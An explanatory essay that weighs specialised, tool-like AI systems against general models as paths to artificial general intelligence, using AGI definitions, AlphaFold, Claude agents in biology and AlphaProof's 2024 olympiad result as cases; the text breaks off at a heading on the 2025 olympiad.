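# Tool-like or general AI: which is the more plausible path to artificial general intelligence?

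## What the question asks

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with roughly the breadth of ability that a person has. Mark Gubrud used the phrase in a 1997 paper. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) reports that Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, coined it again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's paper. The argument about the right path to AGI is about as old as the term. The term caught on among researchers who thought their field had become too narrow. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue had beaten the grandmaster Garry Kasparov, and some researchers felt that colleagues who trained machines on single games had lost sight of broadly capable ones. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell tells this history in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*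 (2024). In the same article, Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, remembers the term as a put-down and points out that many of the "narrow" projects later helped advance machine intelligence.

Two pictures of AI underlie that argument. In the first, AI is a tool that helps people do what they have decided to do faster, and even a large collection of excellent tools does not add up to general intelligence. In the second, a single system learns from a wide range of material and combines what it has learned, so that progress in one field carries over to the next and the system's general ability grows.

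Both views draw on older theories of the mind. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) traces one to Marvin Minsky, an AI pioneer who described the mind as a large collection of special-purpose programs, and the other to Alan Turing, who in 1950 compared a child's brain to a notebook with little mechanism and many blank sheets. Chollet thinks both are probably wrong about people. Humans acquire most of their skills during their lives, but they learn fast because they are born with useful assumptions about objects, numbers, space and other agents.

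### Four separate contrasts

A shovel does one job, does nothing until someone picks it up, is one item among many in the shed, and never gets better at digging. Software can have some of these properties without the others, as three familiar products show: a translation program, a chess engine, and an office assistant that handles letters, calendars and accounts.

The first distinction is breadth, which separates narrow systems from broad ones. The chess engine is narrow and the office assistant is broad. The translation program is hard to classify because it performs a single operation on texts about any subject. Breadth is independent of skill. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026), contrasts pocket calculators, which are superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter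 Norvig of Stanford made a similar point in Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023). They compared those models to ENIAC, the 1945 computer, which was already general-purpose even though later machines far outclassed it.

Whether a system is a tool or an agent is a separate question from whether it is narrow or general. A tool returns a result and stops, as the translation program does. An agent takes a series of actions towards a goal and adjusts to the results. The chess engine is narrow, but it acts as an agent during a game because it tries to win by choosing each move in response to its opponent's last one. An office assistant can be either. It is a tool if it drafts a letter on request and stops, and an agent if it is told to arrange a conference and then writes to hotels, reads their answers and changes the dates when the best hotel is full.

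Systems also differ in whether they are built as one model or assembled from parts. The office assistant might be a single trained network, or it might equally be a program that sends foreign letters to the translation program and invoices to an accounting program, and the customer might never notice the difference.

The remaining contrast is between doing tasks and learning them. Legg and Hutter observe in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it. An office assistant that performs eighty tasks on its first day and the same eighty a year later likewise differs from one that starts with twenty and learns the firm's filing system on the job. Burnell and colleagues note that many current systems learn only during training or "in context", meaning from material they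 are given during a session.

The two views can therefore be partly combined. A broad assistant could consist entirely of narrow parts, and a single model with very wide knowledge could be limited to answering questions. On the path to AGI, the two sides disagree mainly about whether breadth will come from one system's learning or from people building specialised systems and joining them up.

### How developers make a general model

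Most of the general systems in dispute today are large language models, and developers make them in stages.

Both paths begin with text prediction. A neural network, which is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, receives a passage of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Training compares this forecast with the token that actually came next and adjusts the numbers to make that token slightly more probable. According to *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026), repeating this over an enormous body of text produces representations of the statistical regularities of language. More surprisingly, a model with 175 billion of these numbers could also pick up a new task from a few examples in its input, with no further training.

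The training task is as narrow as chess. Agüera y Arcas argues in Musser's article that it can still produce breadth, because predicting text takes considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar. To complete "the litmus paper touched the acid and turned", for example, a network needs a fact of chemistry. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objects in the same article that a truly intelligent system would not have to take in the whole Internet first. His objection is about how much data the model needs to learn, whereas Agüera y Arcas's point is about what it can do afterwards.

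A network trained only to predict text continues the document it is given. Given a question, it may well produce more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. Developers correct this with instruction training, in which they train the network further on requests paired with good answers, and often on judgments about which of two answers is better.

The next stage is reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. The developers supply problems whose answers software can check, such as mathematics exercises or programs that must pass a test. The model writes many attempts at each problem, the software scores them, and training makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely. A model that has had a lot of this training and works through a problem at length before answering is called a reasoning model. Human examples matter less here than in the earlier stages, because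 the reward depends on the result and the model can reach it by a method that nobody demonstrated.

The last ingredient is the harness, the software around the model that supplies memory, tools and instructions. The harness gives the model a goal and a list of tools. The model writes a request, such as a database search. The harness runs the search and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then writes its next request. This loop turns a text predictor into an agent. It also lets an office assistant use the old translation program or the chess engine.

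In practice, the harness makes it hard to distinguish one model from an assembly. Burnell and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, argue that evaluators should test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because developers often do not disclose its inner workings and its parts may not separate cleanly. They acknowledge that the intelligence a test attributes to a model then depends on its harness, as if a calculator made a person more intelligent. A high score by a system with many tools is therefore ambiguous evidence about which path is more plausible, unless someone also finds out how much the model can do without the tools.

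### Definitions of AGI

Whether a system counts as AGI depends on what one measures. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), who deny that even human intelligence is general, sort existing definitions by two criteria in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. The first is whether the system must already do the tasks or only be able to learn them. The second is which tasks count, ranging from any task at all to the important ones that humans can do.

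Legg and Hutter have the widest scope. They start from an informal idea, an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn it into a formula for what they call universal intelligence:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

π is the agent, which can be any rule that chooses the next action based on the history so far. μ is one environment, such as a game of chess or of guessing coin tosses. E is the set of all environments that follow computable rules and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. V is the expected total reward for agent π in environment μ. K(μ), the environment's complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. The weight 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> halves with every extra bit, so an environment with a ten-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024 and one with a twenty-bit description has a weight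 of about a millionth. Υ is the weighted sum of V over all environments in E.

Deep Blue scores very low on this measure. It does extremely well at chess, but chess carries little weight because its rules take a fairly long program to describe, and Deep Blue scores almost nothing everywhere else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very simple learner that keeps a table of what it observed, what it did and what reward followed. Nine times in ten the learner repeats the action that looks best, and otherwise it acts at random. No program can compute K in general, so the formula defines a concept that testers can only approximate for a real machine.

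Chollet defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how well a system turns its built-in knowledge and experience into new skills over a range of tasks, allowing for how much those tasks differ from what it already knew. Developers can produce any level of skill with enough built-in knowledge or training data, so skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence. A person who plays chess well must have learned it with a general ability to learn, since nobody is born knowing chess, but a chess program's skill may come entirely from its programmers. If two translation programs reached the same quality in a new language, one from a billion sentences and the other from a grammar and a few hundred pages, Chollet would call the second far more intelligent.

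In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at DeepMind proposed levels that grade performance and breadth separately. "Emerging" systems match or slightly exceed an unskilled person. "Competent" ones reach the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" ones the 90th, "Virtuoso" ones the 99th, and "Superhuman" ones outperform everyone. Each grade has a narrow and a general version. According to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, is Virtuoso Narrow AI, while the language models of 2024 were only Emerging AGI. Scientific American noted that the proposal left open which tasks to test and how many make a system general. The two-way split in breadth also drew criticism, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel replaced it with five grades, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026). DeepMind's successor framework, by Burnell and colleagues (2026),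 compares systems with a sample of adults on ten mental faculties, including learning, memory and social cognition, but the profiles it shows are of imaginary systems.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its checklist takes ten broad abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence and gives each a weight of 10%. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and its GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but both models scored zero for storing new information in long-term memory. These scores are already dated, since OpenAI has released newer models, but they show that a total can hide a complete lack of one ability. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) rescored the same results with a geometric mean, which multiplies scores instead of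 adding them, so one very weak area sharply lowers the overall score. GPT-4's general knowledge score fell from 80 out of 100 to 6.3 because it had scored zero on culture, while GPT-5's fell only from 90 to 87.1.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI in economic rather than psychological terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The 4gravitons blog post *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term* defends this approach by comparing AGI to the word processor. No single scientific capacity corresponds to "processing words", yet the product covered enough of a typist's tasks to transform office work. AGI could likewise be a collection of capabilities, covering a wider range of tasks.

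| Definition | What it measures | Do or learn? | Path it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Expected reward over all computable environments | Learn, because the agent starts without knowing which environment it is in | A broad learner |
| Chollet | New skill relative to built-in knowledge and experience | Learn | A broad learner |
| DeepMind's levels | Percentile among skilled adults, over many tasks | Do, though learning new skills is among the tasks | Either |
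| Hendrycks and colleagues | Points for ten human abilities | Mostly do | Either, since developers could add missing abilities one by one |
| OpenAI's charter | Superiority at most paid work | Do | Either, including a large enough bundle of tools |

If a company combined two hundred specialised programs into one product that ran without supervision and did most paid work better than people, the product would meet OpenAI's definition of AGI. Under Chollet's definition it might score close to zero, because programmers supplied all its skill and would have to write another program for each new task. Whether the tool-like path had led to AGI in this case would therefore depend on the definition.

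Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, applied this kind of test to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Using sources from 2024 and 2025, he found that the claim passed only under a definition based purely on performance. It failed under DeepMind's levels, the human-abilities checklist and skill acquisition, and it could not be judged under the economic definition without evidence that the systems were replacing labour. He chose the definitions and did all the scoring himself, and the models have changed since. The result will still depend on the definition, though, unless models become good enough to pass every test.

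### The claim that AGI is already here

OpenAI said in September 2026 that AGI might have arrived or become imminent with its model Astra. The philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen had made a fuller argument in *Nature* that February. They begin by ruling out several requirements. According to Erika Johnson's summary for their university, general intelligence does not require perfection, mastery of every field, a human-like design or superhuman ability, since no individual person has all of these.

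Chen and colleagues then collect evidence in tiers, much as people do when they judge one another. The lowest tier is ordinary conversation, which Turing's imitation game tests. In a 2025 study, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The second tier is expert work, such as achieving gold-medal results in olympiads or solving doctoral-level problems in several subjects. The third is making revolutionary discoveries, which hardly any human does. They conclude that the best language models meet the two lower tiers, and that no one requires more of a person.

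Their answers to objections show that, of the four contrasts, they think only breadth of performance matters. They don't require autonomy. In a passage that readers quote in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they compare a language model to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when someone asked. They don't require fast learning either, because a chess master who needed ten years to learn plays as well as one who needed one. On this view, a very broad tool can be generally intelligent, which fits neither the shovel picture nor its rival particularly well.

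In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the long version of a reply they published in *Nature*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus accuse Chen and colleagues of changing the meaning of "AGI". They argue that the term used to mean flexible competence that carries over to new situations, and that benchmarks are poor evidence of it because developers train on similar material. They add that different processes can produce the same behaviour. Pigeons, for example, have learned to pick out photographs with people in them, including photographs they had never seen, but nobody credits them with flexible reasoning. When people and language models rated the reliability of news sources, the models often reached the same verdicts as the people but stayed confident where there was little evidence and the people held back.

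The reply is largely right about the history. Legg coined the term for a book by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, and that book described AGI as including learning to solve problems that were unknown when the system was built. Gubrud's earlier description included acquiring knowledge. The argument from process is weaker, because a machine can reach its answers differently from a person without its ability being narrow. The news comparison is more about calibration than breadth.

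The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes the point about process more sharply in the discussion at Daily Nous. He argues that a large enough look-up table could in principle give a suitable typed reply to anything, but no one would call the table intelligent, only the people who filled it in. This is an objection to any definition of intelligence based on performance alone. In Chollet's terms, the table is the extreme case of bought skill, because its makers supplied everything and it has learned nothing. Unlike Maudlin's ideal table, a real one would also have gaps, and a task its makers had not foreseen would expose them without anyone looking inside.

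## AlphaFold: a system built for one task

AlphaFold, a neural network from Google DeepMind that predicts the shapes of proteins, is probably the best evidence that a narrow system can do important scientific work. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, who led the project, won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. Goldfeder and colleagues cite it in arguing that AI should specialise. Its implications for the path to AGI depend on how much of its skill came from its designers' knowledge of proteins, and on whether such a system can be extended beyond its original task.

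### The protein-folding problem

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules of twenty standard kinds. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines whether the protein can carry oxygen, cut DNA or bind to a virus. Reading a chain's sequence is easy, but finding its shape in a laboratory can take years. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) puts the number of unique proteins with known structures at about 100,000, compared with billions of known sequences. Predicting the shape from the sequence alone had been an open problem for more than fifty years.

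Some researchers tried to simulate the physical forces that fold the chain, but this took too much computation even for medium-sized proteins. Others looked for clues in evolution. If the 20th and 85th amino acids of a protein touch when it folds, a mutation that makes one of them bulkier may stop the protein from working unless the other becomes smaller. The two positions therefore tend to change together across hundreds of species, and a program that finds such pairs can help predict which parts of the chain are close together in the folded protein.

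### How AlphaFold 2 works

AlphaFold 2, the 2020 version, starts from the evolutionary clues. It searches databases for related sequences from other organisms. One of these databases holds about 2.2 billion sequences in 66 million families. AlphaFold 2 aligns the related sequences in a grid, with one sequence per row and one position in the chain per column. Where it can, it also fetches the known structures of a few similar proteins.

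Besides this grid, the network keeps a table with an entry for every pair of positions, so the table for a protein of 100 amino acids has 10,000 entries. Each entry is a list of numbers that describes how the two positions relate in space.

The grid and the table then pass together through 48 processing blocks. In each block, patterns of joint change in the grid alter the table, and the table influences which parts of the grid the network compares next. The network also revises each pair using the two other pairs that complete a triangle with it, because the distances in a triangle limit one another. If A lies 5 ångströms from B and B lies 5 from C, then A and C cannot be more than 10 apart (an ångström, Å, is a ten-billionth of a metre). The designers arranged the calculation so that the network could easily learn to satisfy this limit, rather than programming it in as a rule.

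The next part, the structure module, turns the table into a shape. It treats each amino acid as a small rigid piece with a position and an orientation. All the pieces begin at the same point, facing the same way, and the module moves and turns them over several rounds. It may break the chain as it does so, which lets it correct one region without moving the rest. The result then goes back to the start of the network, which runs four times in all. Jumper and colleagues extracted a provisional structure after every block and saw that the network reached the shape of one protein almost at once but kept rearranging a difficult coronavirus protein until nearly the end.

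AlphaFold also estimates its own accuracy for each amino acid, on a scale from 0 to 100. On 10,795 protein chains newer than its training data, this score had a correlation of 0.76 with measured accuracy. A biologist can thus rely on a protein's high-scoring core and treat a low-scoring loop with caution.

### The CASP14 result

CASP is a contest, held every two years, in which teams predict structures that experimenters have solved but not yet published. One of its measures is the typical distance between where the program puts each amino acid and where the experiment found it:

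$$\text{RMSD} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert x_i - y_i \rVert^2}$$

Here x<sub>i</sub> is the predicted position of the central carbon atom of amino acid i, y<sub>i</sub> is its measured position after the two structures are aligned as closely as possible, and n is the number of amino acids. Jumper and colleagues leave out the worst-fitting 5% of amino acids so that a few stray regions do not dominate the result, though they acknowledge that this sometimes removes real errors.

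At the CASP14 contest in 2020, AlphaFold 2 had a median error of 0.96 Å over 87 protein domains (sections of a protein that fold as units), less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 Å). The next best method had a median error of 2.8 Å. On 3,144 later chains with no close relative of known structure in its training data, AlphaFold 2's median error was 1.46 Å, so it is unlikely that it did well at CASP14 only because the contest's proteins happened to suit it.

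DeepMind had also won in 2018 with an earlier version of AlphaFold, by a summed score of 68.3 to 48.2 according to *Before and after AlphaFold2*. In 2020 it won by 244.0 to 92.1, as *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates* reports. Totals from different contests are not comparable, but the lead clearly widened. The team had replaced the whole model with a new design between the two contests.

### What is specific to proteins

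Much of that design came from elsewhere in machine learning. AlphaFold uses attention, an operation researchers had developed for language, to decide which positions should influence each other. It also trains partly by filling in hidden amino acids in the grid, much as a language model learns by predicting missing words. Following a method from image recognition, the developers had a first version predict the structures of about 350,000 unsolved sequences, kept the confident predictions and trained a new network on them together with the real data.

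The triangles would suit any set of points in space, but the grid of related sequences makes sense only for molecules with an evolutionary history, and the rigid pieces and their joint angles describe the chemistry of amino acids. Jumper and colleagues say that such physical and geometric assumptions let the network learn far more efficiently from the limited number of solved structures. They left it to discover other things without a formula, including how to place hydrogen bonds, the weak attractions that help hold a protein together.

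In Chollet's terms, much of this skill came from knowledge the designers built in. AlphaFold also learned things they had not built in. But the same network could not work on weather maps or contracts, because it has no way to take them as input.

In 2024, DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs extended the task to complexes in which proteins join with DNA, RNA, ions and small molecules such as drugs (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, 2024). To do so, they had to remove some of the protein-specific machinery. According to *The transformative impact of AI-enabled AlphaFold 3*, a simpler module that works only on pairs replaced the 48 blocks that had processed the grid and table together. *Comprehensive evaluation of artificial intelligence-empowered approaches for protein–aptamer complex prediction* explains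 that AlphaFold 3 also dropped the rigid pieces and joint angles. It instead uses diffusion, the method behind many image generators. It starts with atoms at random positions and removes the randomness step by step until a structure remains.

The broader model, AlphaFold 3, was also more accurate. *Biomolecular Interaction Prediction* reports that it outperformed both conventional docking programs, which only fit small molecules into proteins, and an earlier version of AlphaFold for complexes of several proteins. In 2025 Passaro, Corso, Wohlwend and colleagues released Boltz-2, an open model that predicts both where a small molecule binds and how strongly. Specialised systems can therefore be broadened, and doing so can improve them. But people redesigned the system for each extension, and all these models still work only on molecules.

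### Physics or patterns

If AlphaFold had learned the physics of molecules, its knowledge might carry over to problems unlike those it trained on, whereas learning what solved structures tend to look like should make it do well near its training data and badly elsewhere.

Some of the evidence comes from the developers, who found that AlphaFold 2's accuracy falls substantially when it has fewer than about 30 related sequences to work with. A real protein folds without this information. Jumper and colleagues suspect that the network needs the related sequences to find the rough shape but can refine it without them. AlphaFold also predicts the correct shapes of some proteins that fold only around a haem group, the iron-bearing part of haemoglobin, even though its input doesn't include haem. A faithful simulation given the same input should get those proteins wrong, so the network has apparently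 learned which kinds of shapes go with which kinds of sequences. It does more than look up answers, since it is also accurate on folds that were absent from its training data.

In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics of protein-ligand interactions* (2025), Masters, Mahmoud and Lill tested AlphaFold 3 and three similar co-folding models, which predict the structure of a protein together with whatever binds to it. They changed the amino acids that hold ATP, the cell's energy carrier, in place in an enzyme. In one version they replaced them all with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes nearly all the contacts with the ATP. In another they used phenylalanine, which is bulky enough to fill the pocket. A chemist would expect the ATP to leave in both cases, but the models mostly still placed it where it had been, sometimes with its atoms overlapping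 those of the protein.

Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues approached the same question with real molecules in *Have protein-ligand co-folding methods moved beyond memorisation?* (2025). They collected 2,600 structures of proteins with small molecules, published after the models' training cutoff, and sorted them by similarity to the training data. The models did well on familiar combinations but much worse on unfamiliar ones. The researchers concluded that the models had mostly memorised how molecules sit in protein pockets.

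A defender of AlphaFold could call the altered enzyme an unfair test. Jumper and colleagues describe AlphaFold 2 as trained to give the structure most likely to appear in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of solved structures. That archive contains many molecules in their binding sites but hardly any records of a molecule failing to bind, so the models have had little chance to learn to recognise such failures. This is a fair explanation, but it also means that what the models learned did not transfer to the neighbouring task of predicting whether a molecule binds at all, which drug designers often need to know. The result for unfamiliar molecules is harder to excuse, because that test used the same task on which the models had trained. Both studies examined the systems of 2024 and early 2025, and later ones may do better.

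### What AlphaFold leaves to people

AlphaFold predicts a protein's structure from a sequence that someone gives it. A researcher who studies an inherited disease still has to decide which protein matters, suspect that its shape depends on a partner molecule, and design an experiment that could prove the idea wrong. Jumper and colleagues describe how experimenters use predicted structures to help interpret X-ray and electron-microscope data. The predictions save them a great deal of work at one step of a longer investigation.

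More training data would not change this division of labour, because AlphaFold has no way to take in a question or output a conclusion. In an interview with Fortune (2026), Jonah Cool of Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, called AlphaFold's achievement incredible but said his company wanted to embed AI in the daily work of research teams "across the scientific process".

### General models doing biology

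By 2026, general language models were doing some of the work around the prediction step. Anthropic's research product, Claude Science, connects its ordinary models to more than 60 scientific databases and to toolkits for fields such as genomics and structural biology. It does not contain a special biology model (Quartz, 2026).

The clearest case of such a model operating specialised ones is the design of binders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes a campaign in which two Claude models chose where on each target the binders should attach, ran publicly available protein-design and co-folding programs, compared the results and picked candidates. People approved access requests and kept the computers running but gave no scientific advice after the start. Two outside companies then made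 and tested the proteins. Of 1,320 designs, 354 bound, a success rate of 27%, where 10 to 15% is typical. There were binders for 14 of the 15 targets. Against one target that had been used in an open competition, one of the models reached 40%, compared with 3.7% for the entrants. None of the 90 designs for another target, a smooth bacterial protein with few places to attach, was a confirmed binder.

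These figures do not separate Claude's contribution from that of the programs. The models had a prompt of about 30,000 tokens on how to design proteins and up to 12,500 hours on advanced chips. Anthropic compared two models and two ways of dividing up the targets, but did not compare Claude with and without its tools, or Claude with human experts given the same computing time. The campaign does show that a general model could take over the coordination that normally occupies a specialist for days or weeks, though specialised networks still made the predictions.

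Other work suggests that general agents need this kind of support. A team under the biologist Laura Luebbert asked several agents, including Claude and GPT, to fetch virus sequences from a public database. Even the strongest were not reliable enough for building datasets until the team gave them a conventional program that retrieves records by fixed rules. Accuracy then rose to nearly 100%. The developers of Biomni, an agent that puts hundreds of biological tools under one general system, found that Claude approached diagnosing rare diseases differently from a clinician. Anthropic reports that the agent performed well after the developers interviewed an expert and wrote out the steps. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) go further in *Self-evolving AI agents for protein discovery and directed evolution*. They call general agents insufficient for complex projects in the field and propose an agent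 framework made for proteins.

### The enzyme that Claude's agents found

In September 2026 Anthropic reported a finding that depended less on such tools. Agents running the model Claude Mythos 5 searched for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the team gave the agents a single research brief. Over 21.5 hours and 949 sessions, the agents worked through a database of 1.9 billion groups of similar proteins. One agent carried out each task, a second reviewed it, and agents opened new tasks as they went. They scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins and wrote 19 reports for people to read.

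One report described a reverse transcriptase in viruses that infect bacteria. Its gene sits beside a partner gene and a row of 3 to 21 evenly spaced repeats, each about 200 DNA letters long. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool, but it lacks the genes that usually accompany CRISPR. An agent noticed the pattern while reading the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme, and wrote that it could see the repeats "by eye". It then counted them, compared them with known systems and searched the literature.

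Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that an ordinary search program sorts sequences by features its programmers chose in advance, so it misses oddities they did not foresee. Human experts can spot such oddities but cannot read billions of sequences. The agents did have tools. They ran in Claude Code, a harness that lets the model write and execute programs, and software had already grouped the proteins in the database. But no specialised biology model made the decisive observation. Yoon and colleagues trace it to Claude's own reading of the DNA, and they identified signals inside the network that respond to repeated sequences.

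Calling Claude "general" here needs some qualification, because Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says that the same team also works on training Claude in biology. The finding is also preliminary. The repeats produce distinct short RNAs, which made up as much as 8% of one virus's RNA 15 minutes after infection, so they probably have a function. But nobody knows what it is, and the team has not shown that the enzyme is active. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR editing, called the work "genuinely intriguing", according to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026). Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin was less enthusiastic. He described such systems as good at "grunt work when orchestrated by experts in the field" and pointed out that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists.

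A dispute over credit followed. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, had used Claude extensively in his research and kept drafts of his dissertation in a private account. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that his team had been sharing its research with the model. He told CNN that his unpublished work described "essentially the same finding" (Hunt, *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 2026). Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* (2026) dates the earlier research on these structures to 2022. Mestre does not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, but thinks it more likely that people and existing knowledge guided the search more than the company's description implies.

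If Mestre was first but his drafts never reached the model, the agents rediscovered something absent from the published literature, which takes about as much ability as discovering it. The case for autonomy would be much weaker if the drafts did reach the model, or if the brief had pointed towards the repeats. Mestre says he cannot show that Anthropic took his work, and the brief, as Constantin describes it, was only to find new reverse transcriptase systems. On that account, people chose the enzyme family and the database, and an agent picked out what was unusual in the database.

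## Mathematics: specialised provers and general reasoning models

AlphaFold and the Claude agents mostly did different jobs, so comparing them cannot show which kind of system is better at the same job. Mathematics allows a more direct comparison. A specialised system attempted the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading competition for school pupils, and two general reasoning models attempted the 2025 problems. General models have since proved theorems that professional mathematicians had tried for decades to prove.

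### How AlphaProof works

The specialised system was AlphaProof, from Google DeepMind. It works in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. A Lean user states a theorem and then applies tactics, small programs that each take the proof one logical step further. After every tactic, Lean lists the goals that remain. To prove that some prime number is larger than n, for example, a user might define p as the smallest prime factor of n! + 1, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. The remaining goal is to show that p is larger than n. This is true because n! is divisible by every number from 2 to n, so dividing n! + 1 by any of them leaves a remainder of 1.

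Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, treat this process as a game for one player. The position is the list of remaining goals, a move is a tactic, and the game ends when no goals remain. A neural network with 3 billion adjustable numbers reads the goals, suggests tactics and estimates how many more steps the proof needs. A search program tries the suggestions in Lean and builds a tree of the positions they lead to. At each position s, it follows the tactic a with the highest value of

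$$Q(s,a) + c(s)\,\pi^{1/\tau}(a \mid s)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{N(s,a)+1}$$

Q estimates how close the tactic brings the proof to completion. It equals γ<sup>d−1</sup>, where d is the estimated number of steps left and γ is a number below 1. If γ were 0.9, a tactic with one step left would score 1 and a tactic with eleven steps left would score about 0.35. The rest of the formula keeps the search from settling on one tactic too early. N(s,a) counts how often the search has already tried the tactic, and π is the probability that the network gave it, so this term is large for tactics with a high probability but few trials. The settings c and τ control how much the term affects the search.

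AlphaProof loses one point for each tactic it uses, which favours short proofs. If a tactic splits the goal into parts that need three and ten steps, the penalty for those parts is ten, the length of the longer branch, instead of thirteen. AlphaProof therefore scores best when it divides a problem into parts of similar difficulty.

AlphaProof's network first learned to predict text from about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics. The developers then trained it on 300,000 proof steps from Mathlib, a library of Lean proofs written by people. The main stage was reinforcement learning, which required a great many problems because a prover learns nothing new from proving the same theorem repeatedly, whereas a chess program can keep learning from games that start in the same position. The developers therefore trained a version of Gemini, Google's general language model, to translate about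 a million problems from ordinary language into 80 million Lean statements. Even a bad translation was useful, since it was still a definite statement that AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove. The network learned only from proofs and disproofs that Lean had verified. This stage took the equivalent of 4,000 specialised chips running for 20 days.

For very hard problems, AlphaProof continues training after it receives the problem. Gemini writes simpler and more general versions of the problem, as well as statements that might serve as steps towards solving it. Automatic alterations bring the total to hundreds of thousands of variants. AlphaProof trains on these in the same way as before until it can prove the original, by which point the network is specialised for that one problem.

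Hubert and colleagues tested AlphaProof on past non-geometry IMO problems and on problems from the Putnam, an American undergraduate competition. They also list results for two other specialised Lean provers from 2025, Kimina-Prover and DeepSeek-Prover-V2.

| System | Computing time per problem | Past IMO problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Prover | Not given | Not given | 1.6% |
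| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | Not given | Not given | 5.3% |
| AlphaProof, search only | 2 minutes on one chip | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| AlphaProof, search only | 12 hours on one chip | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| AlphaProof, trained on variants | 50 chip-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| AlphaProof, trained on variants | 500 chip-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

### The 2024 olympiad

An IMO paper has six problems worth seven points each, which contestants work on in two sessions of four and a half hours. In July 2024 AlphaProof and a second specialised system, AlphaGeometry 2, together solved four problems and scored 28 out of 42. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) puts this at the top of the silver range, one point below gold, which 58 of the 609 contestants reached. AlphaProof solved two problems in algebra and one in number theory. One of the three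 was the hardest problem of the year, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2, which pairs a language model with a program for geometrical deduction, solved the geometry problem within 19 seconds of receiving a formal version. It proposed drawing an extra point, which created the similar triangles needed for the proof. Neither system solved the two problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement.

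Experts translated the problems into formal language by hand, and AlphaProof needed two to three days of extra training for each problem it solved. The extra training time was probably decisive, but the hand translation may not have been, because in a side experiment an automatic translator also managed to translate all three of AlphaProof's problems.

Some problems also ask for an answer before the proof ("find all functions such that..."). Gemini generated 500 candidate answers for each of these problems, and AlphaProof discarded those it could disprove within ten minutes. This removed 99% of the wrong answers for one problem and 98% for another, but only 7% for the hardest.

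The specialised prover already relied on a general language model to translate its training problems, generate variants and guess answers. Its silver medal is good evidence that specialised training works, but weaker evidence that specialised parts are enough on their own.

### The 2025 olympiad

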